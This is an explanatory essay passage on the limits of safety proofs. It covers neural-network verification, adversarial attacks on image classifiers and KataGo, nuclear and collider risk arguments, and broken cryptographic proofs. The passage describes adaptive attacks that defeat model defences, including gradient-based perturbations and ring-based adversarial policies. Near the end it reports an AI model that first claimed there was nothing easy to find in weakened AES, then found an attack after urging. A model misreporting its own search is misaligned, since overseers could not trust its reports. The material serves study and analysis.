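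| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The 35 refutations of property 2 turned out to be harmless. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advice, so they may rate "clear" worst even when the intruder is far away. This behaviour was judged acceptable, so the error was in the specification. The refutation of property 8 exposed a real fault, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to deal with it.

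Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice in a given situation, and none states that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. Proving that requires analysing the closed loop, in which the aircraft turns, the situation changes and the network gives new advice. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this loop by working backwards from collisions to the situations that could lead to them. Even assuming perfect sensors, aircraft that obey instantly and manoeuvre ideally, and an intruder that flies straight, they found the system unsafe.

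Such favourable assumptions would weaken a proof of safety, but they make a finding of danger more convincing, since noisy sensors and delays are unlikely to make the system safer. The theorems from 2017 are still true, but a network can satisfy all of them and still give a series of turns that ends in a collision.

Closed-loop proofs have succeeded elsewhere, showing that two open-source sets of collision-avoidance networks keep aircraft apart, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). The paper also develops a hybrid design that combines a compact network with a lookup table whose answers engineers can prove correct. In an earlier version for horizontal manoeuvres, the network took up most of the memory.

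### Proofs about numbers that computers don't use

The proofs for ACAS Xu treat the network's arithmetic as exact, a weakness they share with Bentley's argument about binary search. Real networks use floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of significant digits. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216. The order of additions therefore matters. Adding −16,777,216 and 16,777,216 first and then 1 gives 1, but adding 16,777,216 and 1 first and then −16,777,216 gives 0. A neuron in a large network may add up thousands of products, and different processors add them in different orders. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) treats limited precision and these differences in order as the two most significant problems with floating-point numbers for verifiers.

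A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that verifiers that ignore rounding errors are unsound in practice. One verifier had reported that small changes to certain inputs would never change a trained network's answers, and Jia and Rinard efficiently found small changes that did. They also constructed networks that made another verifier give wrong results, so a dishonest supplier could in principle obtain a certificate for a faulty network.

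Rounding errors are tiny and change an answer only when two scores are nearly equal. Verifiers can guard against such changes by requiring a margin between scores larger than any possible rounding error. Jia and Rinard call for verifiers that model rounding accurately or conservatively.

Reluplex used floating-point numbers too, because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues had written that these checks raised their confidence but did not guarantee soundness. Even with perfect arithmetic, a proof must specify which calculation it covers, and *TAO* (2025) notes that the same network can give slightly different results depending on how the software schedules its operations.

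### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools. Three of the tools settled all 186 queries about ACAS Xu, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, in less than two minutes per query. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours for each proof of property 1, on older hardware.

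One of those three tools, Vibecheck, came second overall. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who had studied the closed loop with Tran, had an AI coding assistant write it in two months, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8. In the main part of the competition, the organisers counted none of its answers as wrong.

A large number of parameters doesn't by itself make proofs impossible. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Each property allows changes to certain pixels, in some cases all of them. But α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 deliberately hard queries about networks that classify much-studied small images, even though those networks had been trained to make proofs easier. Such training lowers accuracy. One of the networks classifies 57 per cent of its test photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove for only 35 per cent that small changes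 make no difference.

Language models are transformers, a type of network with more complicated operations than ReLUs. One of the competition's tests uses two transformers that classify small photographs. They have at most 76,000 parameters and are right about 60 per cent of the time. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties it was given for them. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 2.3 million times as many.

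Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, which may reflect a breakthrough or a bug. The organisers counted ten of ACT's answers on other networks as wrong, and the competition's rules make false proofs hard to catch. If two tools disagree, the one reporting a failure must produce a working counterexample. For these two transformers, the test's designers had already removed every photograph for which a standard attack found a counterexample. A false proof would therefore probably go unnoticed, so trust in ACT's proofs rests partly on nobody having found a counterexample.

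Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that counted as wrong. α,β-CROWN's only such answer came in a test with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The competition doesn't yet require proofs that a proof checker can verify, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Until it does, relying on a tool's answer means trusting the whole verifier.

Only one of the tests in the main part of the competition involves text. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons sorts these lists into two classes. One version is meant to recognise when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. To pass, the network must give the same answer for every list in a box that contains a sentence and its paraphrases. The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662. The proofs cover only the small network, not the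 language model that produced the numbers. The refutations are hard to interpret because a counterexample may be a list that no sentence would produce.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) still describes certifying full-sized language models as a fundamental challenge. A more modest aim is to bound the probability of an unsafe answer, since a language model usually picks its words partly at random and such an answer may be rare without being impossible. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) claims to give rigorous bounds on this probability, where earlier methods gave only estimates. Someone still has to define which answers are unsafe. For ACAS Xu, an unsafe outcome is two aircraft too close together, but nobody has an equally exact definition of harmful advice. Proposals to prove limits on an AI's effects on the world also need an exact definition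 of which effects are unsafe.

### Small changes to pictures

Much of this research concerns small input changes because image classifiers handle them badly. An attacker who knows a classifier's parameters can compute the gradient to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel would push the classifier towards a wrong answer. Changing every pixel slightly in that direction often produces a picture that looks the same to people but gets a different label.

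The first defences mostly came without proofs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year. Seven of them relied on making the gradient useless, for instance by adding a random or abrupt step before the classifier. This stopped the usual attacks, but the misclassified pictures still existed. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly by adapting their attacks to average over the randomness or replace the abrupt step with a smooth approximation.

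Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the network gives most often. It offers a guarantee against every attack of a limited size, including attacks that nobody has invented. The method works for large networks because it uses only the network's outputs and doesn't require analyzing individual neurons.

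Suppose that the noise for each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a noisy copy gets the most common label with probability p. An attacker who moves the picture by a distance r also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Cohen and colleagues' result implies that the share of copies with the original label can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This stays above one half, so the label stays the same, as long as r is smaller than

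R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Nobody knows p exactly, but samples give a lower limit. Suppose σ is 0.5 and all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label. The reasoning behind the 3/T bound applies, with 6.9 instead of 3 because the confidence is now 99.9 per cent. So p is at least 1 − 6.9/100,000, or 0.99993, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 3.8, and R is about 1.9. If a million copies all got the same label, R would rise only to about 2.2.

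This method combines proof with extreme caution. The theorem covers every picture within distance R, and its premise is supported by a finite sample that has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being misleading. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, which must run the network a great many times for each picture. More noise would increase R for the same p but make the pictures harder to recognise.

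A radius of 1.9 is small. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values. If those values run from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white changes three of them by 1. That is a distance of about 1.7, so the guarantee covers it, but changing two pixels this way gives about 2.4, which exceeds the radius. An attacker who spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 values of a typical test picture can alter each by only about 0.005, or a little over one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

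Even a much larger radius would leave out most of what people want from a classifier. A sticker on a road sign or a slight rotation can change a picture by far more than 1.9. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the label is right, since a network can call a cat a dog and keep doing so under every small change. The guarantee must be computed again for each new picture. A guarantee about small numerical changes is even less useful for text, because two requests can use completely different words and ask for the same harmful thing.

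### A superhuman player with a blind spot

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing millions of games against itself and is far better than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the amount of search before each move is measured in visits. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

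*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2023) describes another program, trained solely to beat KataGo. The program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network on any position, but had no access to the network's parameters. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) reports that the program won 97 per cent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo with 4,096 visits.

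The adversary isn't a strong player in general. It wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, and then surrounding the ring. KataGo fails to save the ring in time, although amateurs can easily learn to do so. Human experts have also used the trick.

Self-play had been a vast search for weaknesses, but only in games between copies of the same program, which rarely give each other problems that neither can handle. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing an opponent with identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration, so the program never learns to judge such rings correctly. KataGo's record was good evidence of how it would perform against opponents that play like it, but an adversary can play differently.

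In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to repair the flaw by starting a small share of the self-play games from positions with rings. Later versions performed well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against them.

They also tried a more thorough repair of their own. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With enough search, each new version won more than 95 per cent of its games against the adversary it had trained against, but the final version was still vulnerable.

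| Version of KataGo | New adversary's method | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Long ring | 512 | 81% |

(The last adversary in the table had no access to the versions from earlier rounds. Its training took less than 5 per cent of the computing power that had gone into the version it beat.)

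The repairs helped. KataGo lost less often with more search, and no attack got back to a 97 per cent win rate at high visits. But four of the five successful attacks are variants of the original. The differences are slight to a human player, who can deal with all the rings after understanding one. KataGo learned to handle the examples it had trained on without learning the general rule. A proof would have to treat all such rings as one class, just as the two cases for h₁ covered every x.

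Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the type of network caused the vulnerability. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, so they trained a professional-level Go program based on a transformer, but ring attacks beat it too. Similarly, defences for language models have often stopped the attacks they were built for but failed against attackers who adapt.

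## Arguments that could not be tested first: nuclear weapons and particle colliders

When KataGo lost to a new adversary, its developer could retrain it and play again. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb would have had no second try if the explosion had set fire to the atmosphere. Any trial explosion would have carried the same risk, so they had to rely on an argument to decide whether to go ahead.

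### Setting fire to the air

At a meeting of physicists in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If a bomb made the air hot enough for this, the energy might heat the surrounding air and spread the burning across the planet. Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the first test, Trinity, would not reach the necessary temperature or pressure. But Wiescher and Langanke (2024) point out in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not rule out ignition before the test went ahead in July 1945.

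Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report in August 1946, a year after the explosion. Burning can spread only if fusion heats fresh air faster than that air loses energy. The fragments of fused nuclei share their energy with other nuclei and, more slowly, with electrons. The electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The three physicists compared the two rates at each temperature T:

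safety factor at T = rate of energy loss at T / rate of energy gain at T.

If this ratio is above 1 at every temperature, burning of this kind can't sustain itself.

Where they were unsure of a number, they chose one that exaggerated the danger. In one version, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse as often as their size allows at any speed, although electrical repulsion keeps slow nuclei apart. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, but the safety factor shrinks as the air gets hotter, to 2.5 or less near 116 billion degrees. They estimated that heating enough air that far would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. That is more than a million times the energy of Trinity.

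In their summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they claimed only that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". On their last page they left open a distant possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way. They added that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. They wanted further work because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations".

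Choosing pessimistic numbers protects an argument against errors in those numbers, but not against a process that nobody thought to include. The mathematician Richard Hamming ran into this limit when a colleague at Los Alamos asked him to check the calculation before the test. In his recollection, reprinted in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, he found the arithmetic correct but said he couldn't vouch for the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen, since nobody could have done experiments at the energies involved. The colleague replied that he only wanted the arithmetic checked.

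Physicists could test some of the premises without detonating a bomb. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, who worked on the measurements, recalled that for security reasons nobody told the experimenters directly what they were for. According to Wiescher and Langanke, fusion turned out to be less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory concluded that making the oceans burn would take twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons, compared with 50 megatons for the largest bomb ever tested.

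### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives a predicted yield of 6 to 7 megatons and an actual yield of 15.

The usual explanation concerns the bomb's fuel, which contained two kinds of lithium. A neutron that hits lithium-6 produces tritium, which fuses easily with deuterium. The designers supposedly treated lithium-7 as inert, but fast neutrons can make it produce tritium too. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives this explanation as an example of a model that was too narrow. On this account, the designers could have repeated every calculation and still got about 6 megatons, because none of them included the lithium-7 reaction.

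But this explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), of Los Alamos, call it false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. Calculations with the laboratory's modern programs show that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, and a colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's programs. The explanation had been easy to believe because Los Alamos's figure for tritium production from lithium-7 rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. Bates and Chadwick speculate that the real cause may have been calculations that misrepresented how materials behave under extreme heat and pressure, but they say that nobody may ever fully understand the error.

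If they are right about the materials, rechecking the arithmetic still would not have helped. The designers would have needed better measurements or a second model with different assumptions. If the cause was an arithmetic mistake, more checking could have caught it. The lithium story went largely unchallenged for decades, and three researchers repeated it in a paper about undetected flaws in arguments. Their general point still holds, because the prediction was wrong by a factor of more than two whatever the cause.

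Bravo's higher yield was only part of what went wrong. *CASTLE BRAVO* (2013), a history from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, describes the precautions for Mike, the first test of this size, in 1952. The planners expected 10 megatons but allowed for 50, and they evacuated both the test atoll and the nearest inhabited one. Mike yielded 10.4 megatons and left surprisingly little fallout. Partly because of this result and partly to save money, the planners of the 1954 tests decided to avoid evacuating nearby atolls if they could. Fallout from Bravo then spread over 7,000 square miles. It reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The Bayesian calculation for a program with a failure-free record gives a two-thirds chance of another success after a single success, and Bravo also differed from Mike in both the bomb and the weather.

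### The argument from cosmic rays

Particle colliders accelerate beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them together. Some people feared that these collisions could destroy the Earth, first at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State and later at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. They worried that a collision might shift empty space into a state of lower energy, and that the change would spread at the speed of light. They also worried that a collision might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that converts ordinary nuclei into more of itself, or a tiny black hole that would swallow the planet.

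The main reply appeals to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. Many of these collisions have far more energy than any in a collider, yet the Moon has survived them. Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used the argument in 1983, in a paper on whether empty space is stable. It doesn't require a theory of what the collisions produce, because a vast number of them have already happened. As with tests of flight software, though, they count as evidence only if they resemble the collisions in a collider.

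Cosmic-ray collisions differ from collider collisions in one important way: a cosmic ray strikes a stationary target, so whatever it creates keeps moving fast and may pass through without interacting, while two beams that meet head-on can create something almost at rest. A 1999 analysis for RHIC by Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and a colleague therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. They argued that any dangerous strangelets would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields, end up in new stars and destroy them. From the number of stellar explosions, they calculated a risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3 per cent.

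Five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another gap in the safety argument. Even if collisions had destroyed most planets, every observer would live on one that had survived, so our own survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They repaired the argument by using the Earth's age. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their upper limit on the risk was 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the earlier limit, but it depends on a model of how fast planets form.

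For the LHC, the worry shifted to black holes. Physicists had assumed that tiny ones would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano built an argument with three layers:

1. Several physical theories imply that such black holes decay rapidly.
2. If they don't decay, they probably can't shed their electric charge either. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth, which has survived.
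3. If they are both stable and neutral, either they would need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see.

The third layer largely avoids Tegmark and Bostrom's objection, because we would be here to notice if those distant stars were missing.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, but gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. It also quotes the physicist Lisa Randall, who said in another context that a prediction of low risk means nothing if its assumptions are far more uncertain than the prediction.

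### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues turned this concern into a formula. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, and A that the argument for safety is sound. The catastrophe can happen either with A true or with A false, and never both, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) equals P(X|A)P(A), where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. The other term splits the same way, which gives

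P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

When experts calculate a risk, they calculate only P(X|A). Suppose they get 10⁻⁹, their argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and the catastrophe has one chance in a thousand of happening if it is. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The risk is about a thousand times the experts' figure, and 99.9 per cent of it comes from the possible flaw. Refining the experts' calculation until it gave 10⁻⁴⁰ would lower the total only from 1.001 to 1.000 in a million. The formula also applies to a proof that a failure is impossible. Such a proof makes P(X|A) zero but leaves the second term, which covers mistakes in the proof and false assumptions in the trusted base.

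Ord and colleagues divide soundness into three conditions. The background theory must be adequate (T), the model must represent the situation well enough (M), and the calculations must be correct (C). If C is independent of the other two,

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

If these are 0.999, 0.99 and 0.999, the chance of a flaw is about 1.2 per cent, and perfect arithmetic would reduce it only to 1.1 per cent. Hamming's check could improve only P(C). The same is true of a proof checker, which verifies the steps but not whether the formulas describe nitrogen correctly.

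### How often arguments are flawed

Ord and colleagues estimate P(not A) partly from retractions. In a large database of biomedical research, journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. Researchers using a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions between 1982 and 2002 were due to honest mistakes rather than misconduct. For errors in calculation, Ord and colleagues cite a dosing error rate of 1 to 2 per cent in hospitals, where people have good reason to be careful. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained mistakes.

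None of these figures comes from physics or from risk assessments. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate is higher, but many of the statistical mistakes were small rounding errors that would not change a conclusion. Given these figures, 10⁻³ is a reasonable guess at the error rate for a single argument, and 10⁻⁹ is absurd.

The evidence from mathematics is anecdotal, but it suggests that many published proofs are wrong even though most of the results are true. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* reports that Ralph Boas, who edited a journal that reviewed new mathematical papers, thought most of the new results were true but perhaps half of the proofs were wrong. A mathematician known to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport guessed that about a third of published mathematical papers contained mistakes. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting mistakes in the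 papers of David Hilbert, one of the greatest mathematicians of his time, for a collected edition. She could correct all but one of the papers without major changes to the theorems.

For mathematical papers, P(not A) may be large while P(X|not A), the chance that the result is false when the proof is flawed, stays fairly small. Mathematicians seem to have a good sense of what is true before they can prove it, though it sometimes fails them. In 1908 Josip Plemelj published a solution to one of Hilbert's problems, and experts accepted it until someone found a counterexample in 1989. Published security proofs in cryptography have contained errors too. Anders Sandberg, one of the three who devised the formula, doubts that people who assess risks have a comparable instinct. Mathematicians constantly find out whether they were right, and people who assess the risk of the world ending can't get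 that practice.

### Two guesses and a dropped pencil

Critics can fairly object that the chance of a flaw and the risk given a flaw are both guesses, and that the second matters as much as the first. If the risk given a flaw is 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻³, the total in the example is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, only double the experts' figure. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what this risk should be for the LHC, so they ask how small it would have to be to be acceptable. If society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives, P(X) must not exceed 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, based on the 2008 world population of 6.5 billion. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw must then be below 0.15 per cent.

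A low value needs its own defence, and the formula identifies which number the experts have to defend. A physicist might think 0.15 per cent easy to meet, since a disaster would require several unlikely things to be true together, but the usual reasons for thinking them unlikely come from the same physics that would be in doubt if the argument had failed. In reply to a similar complaint about risks from AI, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that anyone who can't avoid a decision has to use rough, disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

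Experts could also overestimate a risk, but if they put it at 10⁻⁹, the true risk can be only very slightly lower, while it could be much higher. Allowing for mistakes therefore almost always raises the estimate.

The formula can also seem to rule out every action, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. This reply works for the pencil but is less helpful when someone has described a mechanism that is very unlikely but not absurd, and an imaginative person can describe one for almost any action. *Big Bang, Low Bar* mentions this problem, known as Pascal's mugging, and sets it aside for AI on the ground that the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

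A safety argument still has value under this formula. In the example, people with no argument might have put the risk at one in a thousand, and the argument lowered that estimate to one in a million. This is a great improvement, though far smaller than the experts' figure suggests. A single argument can lower the estimated risk by a factor of at most 1/P(not A), which is a thousand here. Lowering it further requires a better-checked argument or a second one.

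### When a second argument helps

Suppose two safety arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 10⁻⁶. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand when no sound argument remains, then using two arguments instead of one lowers the risk from flawed arguments from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹.

Arguments are independent if learning that one is flawed gives no reason to doubt the other. Different authors and equations don't guarantee this, as Knight and Leveson found with their 27 programs. Suppose two arguments each have a 10⁻³ chance of failure, and a tenth of that chance comes from a premise they share. Both then fail with a probability of about 10⁻⁴, so the second argument reduces the risk by a factor of about ten instead of a thousand. The shared premise can be a theory, a set of measurements or a wish. Physicists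 who want to run their collider may accept any argument for its safety too easily, and ten such arguments would all share that bias. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess the risk while another looks for flaws in the assessment.

A backup argument can be more useful than a merely independent one if its author designs it to hold when the first argument fails. The second layer of Giddings and Mangano's argument works this way. Hawking radiation and the loss of charge depend on closely related quantum effects, so if those effects didn't exist and black holes failed to evaporate, they would probably keep their charge too, and the Earth's survival would be evidence that such black holes are safe. But the second and third layers both assume that cosmic rays create the same black holes as a collider, so an error in that assumption would weaken both.

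## AI designs judged on paper: proof, caution and the search for counterexamples

The collider physicists could appeal to collisions that had already happened. Nobody has such a record for an AI more capable than people, and researchers who tried to judge designs for one in advance took much of their debate about proof from cryptography. Cryptographers also have to trust a design before it protects anything valuable. Running a cipher repeatedly can show that it encrypts and decrypts correctly, but it can't rule out that someone will eventually find a way to read the messages.

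### What a security proof shows

In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption scheme with a proof that anyone who can break it can also factor large numbers. The public key is a number n, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. Reading the message means finding a square root of that remainder, which is easy only for someone who knows the primes.

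The proof shows how to factor n using a program that breaks the code by finding these square roots. We pick a random number r, square it and give the program the remainder after division by n. The program returns some s whose square leaves the same remainder, so n divides r² − s² = (r − s)(r + s). There are normally four possible roots, and all of them give the program the same input, so half the time s is neither r nor −r. In that case, the greatest common divisor of r − s and n is one of the secret primes. For example, with n = 77 and r = 10, the remainder is 23. If the program returns 32, the difference is 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77.

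A proof that breaking a cryptographic scheme is as hard as factoring covers every codebreaking program, including those nobody has written yet. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Luke Muehlhauser made this point in 2013 in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the theory of safe AI. He thought the phrase "provable security" was misleading, especially to non-experts.

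Rabin's proof can also be used as an attack. An attacker who tricks the key's owner into decrypting numbers of the attacker's choice can use the owner in place of the program and factor n. Ron Rivest pointed this out soon after Rabin published. The proof was correct, but it covered only attackers who never get such help.

A scheme with a security proof can therefore still be broken if the problem assumed to be hard turns out to be easy, the proof contains a mistake, or attackers do something that the formal model leaves out. Each of these has happened to a well-known design.

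### SIKE, OCB2 and the Wi-Fi handshake

SIKE was a candidate in a competition held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for encryption that would resist quantum computers. It used SIDH, a method David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. Each party has a secret map between two elliptic curves, which are curves whose points can be added together. An attacker sees the two curves and has to find the map. SIKE's security proof showed that breaking it was as hard as solving a version of this problem.

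That version of the problem was easier than the experts believed. To let both parties arrive at the same key, SIDH also published where each secret map sends certain points. *MCSI* (2026) describes this extra data as fatal. Castryck and Decru used it to recover keys in 2022, and others soon extended the attack to every form of SIDH. A laptop could break SIKE in about an hour, and SIKE's designers withdrew it. The theorem is still true, but its premise that this problem was hard turned out to be false.

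Attackers had come close before. In 2020 de Quehen, Kutas and colleagues, in *Improved torsion-point attacks on SIDH variants*, used the same kind of data to break a version of SIDH for groups of six or more people. They stressed, accurately, that their results revealed no weakness in SIKE, which a reader could have taken as reassurance or as a warning. The attack that succeeded two years later relied on a theorem Ernst Kani had published in 1997, so for 11 years the searchers had needed to combine known ideas, not develop new mathematics.

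OCB2, a scheme that encrypts a message and adds a tag that exposes tampering, failed because of a mistake in its proof. Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004, and an international standard included it from 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found that an attacker who obtained the encryption of a single suitable message could forge another that the receiver would accept. Rogaway had proved that one component was secure as long as nobody used it in two particular ways with the same setting. His proof for OCB2 overlooked this condition, which a forger could make the receiver violate while decrypting the last block of a message. A small change to how the scheme handles that block repairs it.

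Short proofs can also contain mistakes. Muehlhauser mentions a signature scheme called OMS, published in 2007 with a four-page proof of one of its theorems. Two years later, other researchers showed that the scheme was easy to break, and the proof was found to contain an error. But a scheme can still be useful even if its original proof was flawed. For an encryption mode called XCBv2, *Security of XCB and HCTR* (2023) reports that later analysts found the original security claims largely wrong, then proved a corrected limit on an attacker's chances for the messages on which the mode is secure.

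The security proof for the Wi-Fi handshake was correct but did not cover every attack. When a phone joins a WPA2-protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford proved that the key stays secret and that each side knows who the other is. Twelve years later Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found an attack that works even though both claims are true.

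On receiving the third message, the phone installs the key. If an attacker blocks the phone's reply, the access point sends the third message again, and the phone installs the same key a second time. This resets the phone's packet counter. WPA2 computes a stream of bits k from the key and the counter, and combines it with each packet, so after the reset two packets p₁ and p₂ can use the same stream. Write ⊕ for the operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Then an eavesdropper can compute

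(p₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ k) = p₁ ⊕ p₂.

If a phone installs the same key twice, it can encrypt two packets with the same secret stream. Combining the encrypted packets cancels out the stream, so anyone who can guess one packet can read the other. The attacker never learns the key, as the theorem guaranteed. But the formal model didn't cover when a phone installs a key, so the proof could not rule out installing one twice.

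### Sixty hours on HAWK

HAWK was a candidate in a later NIST competition, for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) announced a much better attack. Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had found the old bugs in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, developed the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

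HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to recognise when two lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are the same lattice in different positions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker who could find it efficiently, but they had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had one. The model found such a symmetry. For HAWK-256, a deliberately small version, this cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

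The larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security but remove much of HAWK's advantage over its rivals. The HAWK team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement (The Hacker News, 2026).

The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), was most concerned that the attack required no fundamentally new mathematics. He thought somebody had applied the known tools much more thoroughly. As with flight software, a clean record predicts the future only while conditions stay the same. If a new kind of searcher can put in far more effort per year, surviving two years of review is weak evidence that a design will survive two more.

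The same searcher can get different results on the same target. Anthropic also had the model attack weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher, that apply its scrambling step fewer than the full ten times. The first runs found nothing and ended with messages claiming there was nothing easy to find. After a researcher urged the model to look for new ideas, it produced an attack on the seven-step version that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far from practical. If the researcher had stopped after the first runs, Anthropic could have reported that a very strong model had searched and found nothing.

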